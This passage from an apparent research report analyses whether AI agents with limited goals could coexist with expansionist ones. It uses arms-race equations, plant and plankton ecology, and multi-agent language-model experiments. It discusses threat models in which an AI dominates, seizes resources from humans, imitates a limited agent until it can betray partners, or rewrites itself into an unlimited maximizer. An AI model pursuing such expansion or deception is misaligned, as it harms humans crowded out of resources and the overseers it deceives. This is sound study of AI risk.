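dy/dt = l × x − b × y + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how strongly the expense of its own arms holds it back. The terms g and h stand for grievances, and are negative when a side is content. The two sides settle at a stable level only if:

a × b > k × l

Suppose a, b, g and h are all 1. If k and l are 0.5, each side settles at 2 units of arms. If k and l are 0.9, each settles at 10. If k and l are above 1, both sides' arms grow without limit.

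An arms race can start even if both sides are content. Suppose that in Richardson's model the grievance terms, g and h, are −1 and the terms for how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, k and l, are 1.1. If both sides start with fewer than 10 units of arms, they disarm, but if both start with more than 10, they arm without limit. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, reports that Richardson suspected much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness.

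An expansionist makes matters worse because expense does not hold it back. Its b is zero or less, so the stability condition fails however restrained the other side is. For example, a bounded agent with a = 1 and k = 0.5 that faces a rival doubling every year would end up with arms worth about 30 percent of its rival's, in effect a θ of 30 percent.

Slow reactions can also upset a balance that would otherwise hold. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) adds a time lag to the equations and calculates how long the lag can be before the balance breaks down. With a and b at 1 per year and k and l at 0.5, the limit is about one year. With a longer lag, each side responds to conditions that have already changed, and the two swing back and forth by growing amounts.

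Richardson tested his equations on the military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. The yearly increases fitted his prediction very closely, but there were only four of them. Smith points out that domestic politics can also make budgets grow steadily, and that later studies found limited support for the equations. India and Pakistan fitted them fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down around the time both went nuclear. The equations are therefore better for showing how an arms race could start than for predicting one.

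### Why trees are tall

Plants compete for light in a similar way. A tall stem uses material that could have become leaves or seeds, and it brings the plant no extra light if its neighbors are equally tall. Falster and Westoby (2003), in *Plant height and evolutionary games*, describe the height of the world's vegetation as the inefficient result of arms races. *Latitudinal effects on crown shape evolution* reports a model in which competition for light forces trees to build large trunks, leaving them far less productive than they could be.

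Large plants also take a disproportionate share of the light, since high leaves shade low ones but not the reverse. Ecologists call this *size-asymmetric competition*. If two plants shared light in proportion to size, a plant one-tenth the size of its neighbor would get 9 percent. If their shares were proportional to the square of their sizes, it would get only 1 percent. Being able to live on little offers less protection in this kind of competition, because a large competitor can take nearly everything first.

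Measurements on grasses support this, at least for height. *Differences in Light Interception in Grass Monocultures Predict Short-Term Competitive Outcomes* compares how strongly grasses suppressed one another with how tall each grew on its own. A slope of 1 would mean an advantage proportional to the difference in height. The slope was 3.2, with a likely range of 1.5 to 4.9. For differences in weight, the slope was 1.7, but the likely range included 1, so heavier grasses may have had only a proportional advantage.

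Many plants grow tall only when they have neighbors. *On the capacity for rapid adaptation and plastic responses to herbivory* describes an experiment with the wildflower *Plectritis congesta* in which plants with eight neighbors were 115 to 285 percent taller than plants with none, depending on the group.

Some plants also stop growing taller once they have caught up with their neighbors. Botany One's *Height growth regulation in a crowded stand* describes how Nagashima and Hikosaka raised some potted plants above the rest of a crowded group. The raised plants slowed their upward growth until they were about level with their neighbors, even though staying taller could have brought them more light. The treatment also changed the thickness of their stems, so growing taller probably makes a plant less stable. A bounded agent might likewise try to match its rivals but not overtake them. This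 would limit a race between two such agents, but it would not help against a rival that never stops growing.

A plant that can't outgrow its neighbors may do better to stop competing for height. Gruntman, Groß and colleagues (2017), in *Decision-making in plants under competition*, grew a creeping plant among artificial neighbors of different heights and densities. The plant grew upward most when its neighbors were dense but short enough to overtake. Under tall neighbors, it made more leaf area per gram, which helps plants live in shade. Bounded agents facing a much larger rival might likewise gain more from learning to live on less than from trying to keep up.

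*Competitive games among plants* models a race for height in which taller plants keep displacing shorter ones until they put so much into height that none of them can reproduce. But if each plant keeps part of the resource on its own patch, a plant gains less by growing taller, and the race ends while the plants can still reproduce. Secure property could limit growth among AI agents in the same way, because they would have less to gain from it.

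Outside control can also reverse the race to grow. Until the end of the 18th century, farmers measured their harvest by the number of seeds they got for each seed sown, which favored tall, competitive plants. The modern measure is yield per unit of land. According to *Evolutionary and ecological perspectives on the wheat phenotype*, this favors less competitive plants, which use fewer resources competing with one another. But farmers decide which wheat plants reproduce, and bounded agents might have nobody in that position.

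### One thing to guard forever

A plant that puts too much into its stem has less left for seeds, but an AI that already has everything it wants might have no such reason to stop growing. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that an AI that wants to defend even one thing until the end of time will prefer to use all the universe's resources for defense, since aliens might arrive millions of years from now. Even an AI that only wanted one car to be red could always build more defenses to stop anyone from painting it blue. It could also keep gathering evidence that the car was red, since it could never be completely certain.

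Diminishing returns alone do not refute this argument. If spare resources are worth nothing to the AI and gathering them has no downside, even a tiny gain in safety is a reason to gather more. But if gathering carries any risk, the AI has a reason to stop.

For example, suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of losing what it guards, and each unit of defense halves that chance. After 16 units, the chance is about 1.5 in a million, and another unit would lower it by less than one in a million. If gathering a unit carries a one-in-a-million risk of provoking a successful attack, the AI should stop at 16.

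The security dilemma makes this risk likely, since other agents may respond to the AI's growing defenses by arming or attacking. Expansion also creates more to defend. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained that he kept hearing of new regions that Britain had to guard to protect the approaches to India: "Those gateways are getting further and further away from India."

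These replies are weaker if the AI has no rivals left to provoke. It could then gather resources at almost no risk, and the possibility of aliens might be reason enough to continue. The replies are also weaker if threats keep growing, because 16 units would eventually be too few. So the argument in the supplement is most convincing for a single dominant AI. For a bounded agent among many others, it shows only that limited goals do not guarantee limited growth.

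### Defenses that stay affordable

Some defenses can work even if the defender's resources grow more slowly than the attacker's. Encryption is probably the clearest example, though applying it to this model is an inference. Each binary digit added to a secret key doubles the number of possible keys, so if an attacker can only guess, a defender could offset a yearly doubling of the attacker's computing power by adding one digit a year. But an attacker might find a better method than guessing, and encryption protects only information. A bounded agent also needs to protect its power supply and hardware.

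Deterrence can also protect physical things. Jervis gives the example of nuclear missiles on submarines. Neither side's submarine missiles can easily destroy the other's, so each side needs only enough to make an attack unattractive, however many the other has. Critics objected that a side with fewer missiles might look weak, or lose a war fought with limited strikes. Jervis replied that these dangers depend largely on what leaders believe, which governments can influence.

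Deterrence might suit bounded agents especially well, because they own little worth taking. If a rival would gain 1 unit by attacking, a credible threat to destroy 2 units should be enough to deter it, whether it owns 10 units or 10,000. However, the rival might build defenses against retaliation, or attack to remove the threat. Retaliation may also matter little to an AI with copies in many places.

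Bounded agents could also share their defenses. Jervis notes that easily destroyed states have more reason to join a larger, safer unit. In the first model, if one set of defenses were enough for 100 bounded agents, each would contribute about 0.1 units after ten years instead of 10. After 20 years, each would contribute 105 even with sharing. Sharing therefore delays the rise in each agent's contribution by less than seven years, but if the defenses needed level off, it could keep that contribution very small. The members would also need to trust whoever controlled the shared defenses.

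Agreements can reduce both sides' need for defense. In 1922, Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. This made it harder for either country to attack the other's home territory. The security dilemma returned when Japan tried to expand into Southeast Asia. Such an agreement might work between bounded agents if each could check that the others were complying, but not with an expansionist one.

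### Does space favor the defender?

Distance may also be a defense. Assadi mentions a possible case of strong defensive advantage, the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, who continued to live as foragers because farmers had no ships that could reach them. But this protection weakened when other people got better at navigation.

Assadi notes that space might also favor defenders, for instance in tens of billions of years, once the universe's expansion has put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach. But Assadi considers it unclear whether defense will eventually have the advantage, or whether agents would be patient enough to wait for it.

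The philosopher Émile Torres took a much darker view in 2018, arguing that settlers in space would evolve into many species, with their own cultures and politics, that would live in constant fear of one another when they were not at war. A published reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, argues that defenders would have an overwhelming advantage. An invading fleet would have to cross enormous distances, while the defenders could concentrate their forces and would know the area better. Defenders who were losing could destroy everything the invaders had come to take, except the star itself. Attackers who wanted resources would usually do better to settle one of the billions of undefended stars.

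The reply also rejects Torres's suggestion that future weapons could destroy whole galaxies. Scattering the Milky Way's stars would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 Suns. The process would probably last tens of millions of years or longer, so the targets would have plenty of time to prepare.

These are good reasons to doubt that interstellar plunder would be worthwhile, though by the reply's own account there have been no serious strategic studies of the subject. The reply is less reassuring about an attacker that only wants to eliminate a future rival. Such an attacker would not have to land an army or even slow down. A one-ton object moving at 99 percent of the speed of light has about as much energy as 130,000 megatons of TNT, or 2,600 times the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Defenders would have little warning, because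 the object would arrive soon after the light that revealed it. The threat of retaliation might still protect them if they had forces that could survive the attack.

The reply also makes an exception for a very large gap in technology, which it describes as unlikely between groups descended from humans. But such a gap could easily open between a bounded agent that stopped developing and an expansionist that did not. A bounded agent might therefore have to keep improving its technology even if it never needed more territory. As with the defensive advantage that Hanson describes, none of this would help on Earth, where aggressive groups could reach their opponents much more easily, according to the reply.

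### The danger to everyone else

Defensive growth can protect a bounded agent and still harm others. Jervis warns that when expansion is the only way to be safe, even satisfied states have to act like aggressors. In 1799, France's leaders decided that they could keep what the Revolution had already won only by attacking. They were acting out of fear rather than greed, but this made no difference to the neighboring countries.

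Many small agents arming separately could take more resources than the expansionist they fear. Suppose 200 bounded agents each need 1 unit of resources, and each also holds its own defenses worth 1 percent of an expansionist's stock. In a world of 10,000 units, the expansionist would end up with about 3,270 and the bounded agents with about 6,730, all but 200 of which they would use for defense. If one set of defenses could protect all 200 agents, it would take only about 97 units.

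In such a world, AI agents that wanted very little could still crowd out humans who had no defenses. Land and electricity used to protect a modest AI are as unavailable to people as if they were used to make paperclips. But the modest AI would no longer need most of that land and electricity if it could safely disarm, so humans could gain a great deal by helping to arrange an agreement that all sides could trust.

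## Does competition among AI agents produce many specialists or one winner?

Bounded agents would be much safer if no single expansionist could take over. Expansionists would have to compete with one another as well as with bounded agents, and that competition might keep them all in check. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued along these lines in a December 2025 workshop talk in San Diego.

Millidge was answering Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, which makes a version of the selection argument in which only identical growth-maximizers remain. Millidge's counterexample is plankton. They compete intensely for sunlight in ocean water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has replaced all the others.

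He gives four reasons. Returns usually diminish, so a leader gains less from each further improvement. Energy is finite, so an organism that uses more for defense has less for growth and cannot be the best at everything. Each species creates niches for others, for example as their food. When one species becomes very common, all the others have more to gain from specializing in countering it.

Diminishing returns seem the weakest of these reasons when applied to AI. They limit what an agent gains from any one activity, but an expansionist whose first business stops growing can start a second one.

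### When it pays to be rare

Biologists call Millidge's fourth reason *frequency-dependent selection*, which means a type's success depends on how common it is. Suppose 100 AI agents earn their income from two kinds of work. Customers spend 60 units a day on programming and 40 on translation, and the agents in each trade split that money equally.

| Programmers | Translators | Each programmer earns | Each translator earns |
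|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0.67 | 4.00 |
| 75 | 25 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 70 | 2.00 | 0.57 |

If the better-paid type multiplies faster, the population always returns to 60 programmers and 40 translators. Either type recovers when it becomes rare, so the two coexist stably.

Both types survive here because there are two separate sources of income. Now suppose a new kind of agent does both jobs twice as fast and earns twice as much in each. Once nearly all the agents are of the new kind, each earns about 1 unit a day, while the few remaining old ones earn about 0.5 in either job, so being rare no longer helps them.

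Being common can even be an advantage. An AI model's popularity may attract more customers and compatible software (this is an inference). If earnings rose with the number of agents of the same kind, a type with 51 of the 100 places would outgrow a type with 49 and eventually replace it.

### The paradox of the plankton

In 1961, G. Evelyn Hutchinson asked how dozens of plankton species could live together in the same water when they all need the same few resources, mainly light and some nutrients. Under the rule that Levin later made precise, there should be no more species than limiting factors. Hutchinson called this conflict the *paradox of the plankton*.

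He proposed that the seasons change the conditions before any species has finished excluding the others. Ecologists have since proposed other explanations. Viruses and grazing animals may attack whichever species is most common. The water is also less uniform than it looks, since light fades with depth and currents keep patches apart. In 1999, Jef Huisman and Franz Weissing showed with a mathematical model that competition for three or more resources can make populations rise and fall indefinitely, which allows more species than resources to persist.

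In most of these explanations, different things limit different plankton species, or something keeps interrupting their competition. Plankton are therefore poor evidence that diversity survives without niches. Some of the explanations could apply to AI. Hackers, for instance, have the most to gain from attacking the most widely used system, which could limit its spread. But while a summer species gives way to a winter one when the season changes, an AI that could quickly retrain itself for new conditions might not have to give way to a specialist.

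### Power gaps and coalitions

Millidge also argues that competition produces cooperation, because a group that works together can defeat individuals who fight alone. He traces human kindness and anger at cheats to this, and thinks that competing AIs might develop something similar. But he lists conditions for cooperation, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and memory of how others have behaved.

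Millidge is unsure whether AIs would meet these conditions. Differences in power might become very large, though he notes that the strongest AI could still be weaker than all its rivals combined. If one AI has 30 percent of all power and 70 rivals have 1 percent each, the rivals can stop it by acting together, but they probably can't if its share passes 50 percent. AIs with a single narrow goal, such as making paperclips, would also have less to trade than humans, who want many things. And if AIs can merge into one mind, he thinks the world may end up with a single, permanent winner.

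One experiment supports his concern about power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), language-model agents took money from a shared pool that grew back over time. Groups whose agents had equal power kept the pool nearly full. When some agents had more power than others, the pool collapsed earlier and more often.

Readers of the talk's transcript raised further objections. One pointed out that cooperation among AIs might not include humans, and compared AIs to companies, which have reputations and keep agreements, though a world containing only companies would be dead. Another argued that an agent that cooperates only because it benefits will betray its allies as soon as the benefit ends. A third thought that people are too trusting to survive among selfish agents that copy themselves quickly.

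The first objection seems the most serious for bounded agents. A coalition against a dominant AI would protect bounded agents only if its members wanted their help or happened to care about them. Millidge's main suggestion is to make as many AIs as possible share human values, so that the few paperclip makers would face a large majority with good reason to stop them.

### Learners that divide up the work

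Several recent experiments test whether competition makes artificial agents specialize. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (Li, 2026), eight learning programs competed to make forecasts from six sets of real data, including weather records and cryptocurrency prices. Conditions kept changing, for instance between clear, cloudy, rainy and extreme weather, and each program chose among five forecasting methods. After each of 500 rounds, only the program with the best result learned from that round.

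Li measured specialization with an index that is 0 if a program has no preference among conditions and 1 if it prefers only one. In the last column of the table, I converted the average scores into a more familiar form, assuming there are four conditions and a program gives equal weight to the three it doesn't favor.

| Setting | Average index | Weight on the favorite condition |
|---|---|---|
| Competition plus a bonus for winning in one's favorite condition | 0.75 | About 93% |
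| Competition alone | 0.33 | About 70% |
| Choosing methods at random | 0.13 | About 53% |

Competition has an effect without the bonus, but only about a third of the increase over random choice remains. Li nevertheless concludes that competition alone is enough to produce specialists. The index also gives the same score to eight different specialists as to eight programs that all prefer the same condition. The specialists in each population used 87 percent of the available methods between them, which is better evidence of a division of labor. The mixed populations also performed 26.5 percent better, on average, than populations in which every program used the single best method.

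The programs specialized only when conditions varied and different methods suited different conditions. With only one condition, the index fell below 0.1. Li expects that softer competition, with several winners per round, would produce less specialization. No program could die or multiply, so the experiment shows how agents might choose niches but not which of them would survive.

Language models don't always find niches. In *Market-Bench* (2026), they competed as traders who bought stock at auction and advertised it to customers. Their slogans quickly converged on the same generic style, and the models failed to maintain distinct market positions.

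*The Clone Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, explains why competition may leave AI agents all behaving alike. It proves that agents can behave identically even when each is doing as well as possible by its own standards. An attacker who finds one weakness can then exploit the whole population. Until an attack comes, no agent does worse by being like the others, so none has a reason to change.

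The paper's remedy is a learning rule that gives agents a bonus for choosing rare actions. Compared with a standard learning rule in six simple games, it reduced a measure of how often agents acted alike from 0.569 to 0.430. The success rate of attacks fell from 61 to 47 percent, and the agents kept 94 percent of their combined payoff. As in Li's experiment, much of the diversity came from a bonus the designer added. Real attackers might also increase diversity by making common behavior more dangerous, but only after some attacks had succeeded.

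### Seven models and one resource

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies agents that all seek the same resource at once, like electric cars looking for a charger. Seven small language models competed for a resource with room for one to six of them. In each round, every model used recent rounds to forecast demand, and each agent then either tried to use the resource or waited. If there was room for everyone who tried, they scored a point and those who waited lost one. If too many tried, the scores were reversed.

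In the most complex version, agents could learn to follow their forecasts or do the opposite, and like-minded agents could form groups. Within about 50 rounds, the seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent in neither group. When there was room for fewer than half the agents, the groups reduced overloads, by about 12 percentage points in one comparison, because three agents moving together cause smaller swings in demand than seven would. When there was room for more than half, the groups made overloads slightly more common.

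With room for only one agent, the resource was overloaded in 91.5 percent of rounds, yet agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2 percent of the time. Johnson compares this to tribal dominance, but at least about nine in ten of these wins came from waiting instead of using the resource, because an agent that used it could win only in the 8.5 percent of rounds without overload.

The title's claim also needs a qualification. The simplest agents caused the fewest overloads when the resource was scarce, but Johnson had set them to try for it at exactly the rate that matched its capacity. The more sophisticated agents never learned that capacity. Johnson also programmed the rule for forming groups, so the experiment doesn't show that AI agents would form groups unprompted.

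An older game of this kind shows that competition can produce one winner while behavior stays varied. *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997) describes players who repeatedly choose between two options, and the smaller group wins each time. In one version, a clone of the best player regularly replaces the worst. Eventually all the players are clones, but they can still choose differently because each keeps its own record of which strategies have worked.

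### Programs that copy themselves

Researchers have bred self-copying programs since about 1990, when the biologist Thomas Ray released one into a simulated computer called Tierra. Copying errors soon produced parasites, which were much shorter than the original because they had lost the copying instructions and used their neighbors' instead. The original species had created a niche for the parasites, but they could not take over completely because they could not survive without hosts.

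Avida, a later system, gives programs extra computing time for performing logical operations. In 2004, Stephanie Chow and colleagues supplied it with nine limited resources, each tied to a different operation, and a single ancestor evolved into several coexisting species. The most species evolved when the supply was moderate. When resources were very plentiful, programs gained little by using one that others neglected.

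In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) studied theft in an experiment of this type. They started with 16,384 short programs made of random bytes. The programs met in pairs, received a fixed amount of energy each round, and spent some of it on every instruction. Some evolved to reproduce by writing their own code over their partner's.

Programs could also steal energy, but a thief gained only 80 percent of what its victim lost. If two programs stole 10 units from each other, each ended up 2 units worse off. Stealing became rare even when programs met at random and could not remember one another, because it used up energy that the thieves needed for copying. When some programs received more energy than others, populations collapsed into simpler programs with less energy if programs met at random, but not if they met only their neighbors.

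Jha and colleagues call the programs that don't steal "cooperative", but caution that even these reproduce by overwriting others. None of them stops copying because it has enough. So the experiment shows that expansionists can learn not to waste a shared resource, but not that they would leave a bounded neighbor alone.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, gave similar programs mathematical problems to solve. When they divided the population among several linked tasks, solutions to the easy tasks led to solutions to harder ones. The niches therefore helped the population develop new skills as well as preserve old ones.

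### Language models that can run out of energy

Experiments with language models now include scarcity, and some include birth and death. The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, described in the first section, gives the clearest measure of how far one founder's descendants can spread. When agents paid for each word, the leading founder's descendants made up 93 percent of the final population on average. The figure was 47 percent when agents instead paid fines for wrong answers, and 32 percent when the experimenters removed agents at random.

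The market that charged for words therefore nearly had one winner. The difference between the two markets is harder to interpret, because the one with fines replaced about 0.7 agents per round, compared with 2 in the other, and slower turnover alone would have preserved more lines. All the agents in a run also answered the same question each round, so there was only one niche to fill.

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli, 2026) put five different language models into a society where writing used energy and correct answers to exam questions earned it. Larger models used more energy per token. When each agent's goal was to maximize its own energy, the three small models lasted all 30 rounds in every run, while the two larger ones lasted 14 and 5 rounds on average. All five survived when every model used the same amount of energy per token, so the rule for energy use determined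 which models shut down.

Changing the goal also changed who survived. When Hansen and colleagues told the agents to maximize the group's total energy, the small models gave energy to revive the larger ones, and in some runs they ran out themselves. In a variant where agents could use a little energy to sabotage work that others wanted to do, they did so only four times across all the runs. But every agent in a run had the same instruction, which set no upper limit, so by this report's definition they were all expansionists, whether they were maximizing their own energy or the group's.

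*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to mixing agents with different goals. Its agents lived in a simulated hunter-gatherer society, where they could hunt, share food, rob one another and have children who inherited their moral type. Each run began with two agents of each type. The table shows how many of the 20 runs, across four settings, still had each type at step 80 (totals calculated from the paper's results).

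| Moral type | Cares about | Runs in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Everyone | 12 |
| Reciprocal | Those who care about others in return | 10 |
| Kin-focused | Its own family | 8 |
| Selfish | Itself | 4 |

On average, only 1.7 of the four types survived. Each type began with two founders, so some probably died out by chance. The selfish type was also at a disadvantage because newborns usually needed food from their parents, and selfish agents, by definition, gave them none. An AI copy needs no such care, so selfish AI agents might do considerably better.

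Agents may also expand without being told to. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that language-model agents in a simulated landscape reproduced without instructions, and their numbers grew exponentially when food was plentiful. The paper suggests that the models have an inner drive to reproduce. A simpler explanation is that reproduction was one of the few actions available to them, since the experimenters had switched off attacking and sharing.

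### Equations for humans and AI

None of these experiments includes humans as a separate population. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) does, using equations that track human well-being, AI development, governance and conflict over time. In the model, humans and AI benefit each other, and governance restrains conflict between them.

Chakraborty ran the model from 1,225 combinations of starting levels of AI development and governance. About 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to AI domination, and 7 percent to a state in which neither side benefited much. Starting with more advanced AI made domination more likely. A coexistence score fell from 0.99 to 0.32 when governance was removed, and to 0.35 when governance was very strict, because strict governance held back useful AI.

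These percentages depend on Chakraborty's choice of starting points and on invented parameters, so they are not real-world probabilities. The equations also include a term that stops runaway growth, so the model rules out by assumption the main concern for bounded agents.

### Diversity of skills and diversity of goals

Plankton species differ in how they get light and nutrients, but all of them multiply whenever they can. In this report's terms, they are thousands of kinds of expansionist living side by side. Their coexistence shows that competition can preserve many ways of getting resources, but not that it would preserve an agent that stops expanding when it has enough.

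The artificial populations have the same gap. The next table shows which of them include the features needed to test bounded agents.

| Experiment | Can agents multiply? | Can the population grow? | Do goals differ within a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li | No | No | No |
| Johnson | No | No | No |
| Hansen and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Jha and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
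| Zhou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Even the agents in the last row share the basic aim of surviving and reproducing as much as possible, but they differ in whom they are willing to help.

Many specialists could also belong to one winner. A single expansionist might run one copy that writes software, another that trades electricity and a third that designs chips. The economy would look varied, but all the profits would serve the same unlimited goal. Conversely, a thousand bounded agents with different goals might all use the same AI model and have identical skills. The variety of skills in an economy is therefore weak evidence of which goals are surviving.

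Diversity among expansionists could still help bounded agents indirectly. Rivals might prevent any one expansionist from growing strong enough to ignore everyone else. But together they might also use up resources faster than one would alone. In the earlier example with electricity and water, each type of agent left some of the resource that did not limit it. A third type that was good at using these leftovers could consume what a bounded agent had been living on.

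### An experiment that would test it

A direct test, proposed here, would put bounded and expansionist agents that differ only in their goals into the same environment. All the agents would run on the same language model and have the same tools. Each would need energy to keep running, and the environment would supply a fixed amount per round. Expansionists would spend any surplus on launching copies. Bounded agents would keep a modest reserve and launch copies only to replace lost members, up to a total of, say, 100.

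The experimenters would first let each kind live alone to measure how many agents the environment could support and how little energy each kind could live on. They would then add a few bounded agents to an established population of expansionists, and a few expansionists to an established bounded population. Coexistence theory predicts which newcomers should increase, so the experimenters could write down the prediction before running the test.

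To separate the effects of goals from those of skills, researchers could give half the agents of each kind more efficient tools. If only the efficient bounded agents survived, their efficiency would explain their survival. Further runs could allow or prevent theft, change how often agents shut down at random, or add a second source of energy that only one kind could use.

The experimenters would need many runs, and a control in which the two groups differed only in name, because one type can take over by luck. If two types are equally good and the total number of agents is fixed, a type that starts with 5 members out of 100 has a 5 percent chance of eventually taking over. The experimenters would also have to check that the bounded agents stopped when they had enough, because language models have readily reproduced without instructions to do so.

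Much of the software already exists in the simulation by Zhou and colleagues, which includes inheritance, robbery and limited food and lets researchers change the agents' traits. Researchers would still have to remove the agents' shared aim of reproducing as much as possible. The most useful measurement would be how much energy each bounded agent had at the end, since a count of survivors would not show whether they still had enough. If bounded agents kept their reserves only in the runs without theft, that would suggest they depend on secure property. If they also kept them when theft was possible, Millidge's optimism would have much better support than the evidence from plankton can provide.

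## Would bounded agents stay bounded?

Researchers running an experiment can discard any agent that stops behaving like a bounded one, but outside the laboratory nobody may be checking. If bounded agents' goals gradually expanded, the agents would become another expansionist population, and coexistence would end without any competitor displacing them. This could happen because competition favors agents with larger goals, or because agents and their developers change the goals.

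### Predictable partners

A writer on the forum LessWrong argues that competition favors limited goals, because others will prefer to trade and ally with homeostatic agents, which might turn hostile only at times that are easy to predict. For example, a homeostatic agent that is thirsty may betray whoever stands between it and water, while a paperclip maximizer might cooperate for decades and then attack because its forecasts had shifted slightly.

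Suppose a deal earns a partner 10 units if an agent keeps its word and loses the partner 100 if it doesn't. The partner should accept only if the chance of betrayal is below one in 11. Now take two agents that would each betray 10 percent of their partners on average. If the maximizer's betrayals could come at any time, nobody should deal with it. The homeostatic agent is short of something a sixth of the time, when it would betray half its partners, but otherwise it would betray only 2 percent. Partners who can see when it is short can safely deal with it the rest of the time. (These figures are invented.)

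Other participants in the discussion replied that a maximizer could imitate a homeostatic agent and stop only when a rare opportunity came up. The writer doubts that training would build much skill at pursuing a long-term goal that so rarely made a difference. That is a fair point about how such a goal might first arise, but an agent that already had one could keep up the imitation for as long as that served the goal.

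Critics also pointed out that enemies can exploit a predictable agent, just as someone who wants a house to be cold can hold a match under the thermostat. Homeostatic agents might therefore make good assistants but poor guards or soldiers. The writer answered that a maximizer with a false belief can be exploited too. That is true, but a maximizer always has a reason to look for its own mistakes, while a homeostatic agent may have none if its readings look normal.

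Another participant expected the surviving agents to be the ones that try hardest to survive. The writer agreed, but thought this favored agents that only maintain the conditions they need, because they have no extra goal to divert them from surviving. That gives them an advantage over paperclip makers but not over locusts, which have no such goal either and keep multiplying after their survival is secure.

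### One want without a limit

As the first section explained, If Anyone Builds It argues that a single insatiable want makes an agent insatiable overall. For example, suppose an agent has 99 wants that each need 1 unit of resources and are worth 1 point when met, plus one unlimited want worth a thousandth of a point per unit. In a world of 10,000 units, the agent would put 99 percent of those units into the unlimited want, which would supply only 9 percent of its points.

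An agent with more wants is more likely to have one without a limit. Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI suggests that training might give an AI goals with a hundred pieces, and that at least one would probably reward using a little more energy. He adds that goals without limits are simpler, since a limit on space, time or effort is something extra that training would have to produce. If each of 100 wants had an independent 1 percent chance of being unlimited, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one was. But wants that come from the same training may share a limit. For instance, if they all concern the task at hand, having more of them adds little risk.

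The argument also assumes that an agent's overall satisfaction is the sum of how satisfied each of its wants is. If an agent were only as satisfied as its least satisfied want, it would gain nothing by pursuing the unlimited want after meeting the others. Homeostatic agents may be somewhat like this, because they attend to whatever is running low.

Even when wants do add up, a weak unlimited want may not be worth fighting over. The agent with 99 satisfied wants would gain a thousandth of a point by seizing one more unit. If it could lose all 99 points to retaliation, it should seize the unit only if the chance of retaliation is below about one in 100,000. It would therefore be dangerous mainly to those who could not resist it.

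Modest behavior is weak evidence that all of an agent's wants are limited. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has ever offered the universe to people who seem unambitious. Similarly, an AI that has only controlled a small budget hasn't shown what it would do with far more resources.

### When good enough is enough

As the example of the red car showed, an agent with a limited goal might never stop checking that it had succeeded. Suppose an AI is 90 percent sure that it has finished its task, and each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. It will keep checking forever if a check uses up nothing, but it will stop after five checks if each one uses up a millionth of what the task is worth.

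An agent could also settle for a fixed level of confidence. If 99.9 percent were enough, two checks would do. Economists and AI researchers call an agent that accepts "good enough" a *satisficer*. The LessWrong writer proposes something similar for homeostatic agents that plan ahead. Such an agent might store more power only while it saw more than a 1 percent chance of running out in the coming year. It would reduce a danger only until it was small enough, contrary to critics' objection that any agent trying to stay in balance is really a maximizer.

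A satisficer might not remain one, however. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), by the co-author of the plan to dismantle Mercury, describes a satisficer that is content with an expected total of nine paperclips. A 90 percent chance of ten would satisfy it. But it could also reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer, because:

expected paperclips with a maximizer ≥ expected paperclips with a satisficer

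If rewriting itself is easier than working out a plan, it may well do that.

A reader's example shows how rewriting itself as a maximizer could be the only way for a satisficer to meet its target. Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows she would accept the nine, so she expects (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9, so she rewrites herself as one.

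The example depends on Sally's target and on her inability to plan ahead. With a target of 8.5, she would not need to change. If she could commit to a whole plan before the toss, she could decide to refuse the nine and remain a satisficer.

Whether an agent stays bounded also depends heavily on what it counts as good enough. The table compares three designs from the discussion of Armstrong's post.

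| What the agent wants | With a 90 percent chance of ten paperclips, it | Would it want to become an unlimited maximizer? |
|---|---|---|
| An expected total of at least nine | Stops | Possibly, if that is an easy way to reach nine |
| As many as possible, up to nine | Keeps working, since it might have none | No, since paperclips beyond nine are worthless to it |
| An expected total between eight and 11 | Stops | No, since a maximizer would overshoot |

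A satisficer might instead build a maximizer to do its work. Yudkowsky compares such a satisficer to a very lazy person who could create hard-working genies. The satisficer might reach its target within a day, while the maximizer kept gathering resources. But a bounded agent has a selfish reason not to build a maximizer, which could take the resources the agent depends on. Agents that don't look beyond reaching their target are the most likely to build one.

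A satisficer could also do harm without building anything. Suppose it wants at least 100 paperclips and picks at random among all the plans that would work. An agent can do many more things with great power than without it, so most of those plans may begin by acquiring power. If so, the satisficer would probably choose one of them. Ranking the plans by how few resources they use would avoid this, as would copying what a person would do.

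### Limits on effort, time and place

A designer could penalize an agent for using resources. An agent that gained 1 point for each paperclip up to nine, and lost a hundredth of a point for each unit of energy it used, would soon have no reason to continue. But the penalty would also have to cover energy used by anything the agent built, or the agent could avoid it by building a machine to do the work. Armstrong thinks that only an exceptionally well-written rule would block every such workaround.

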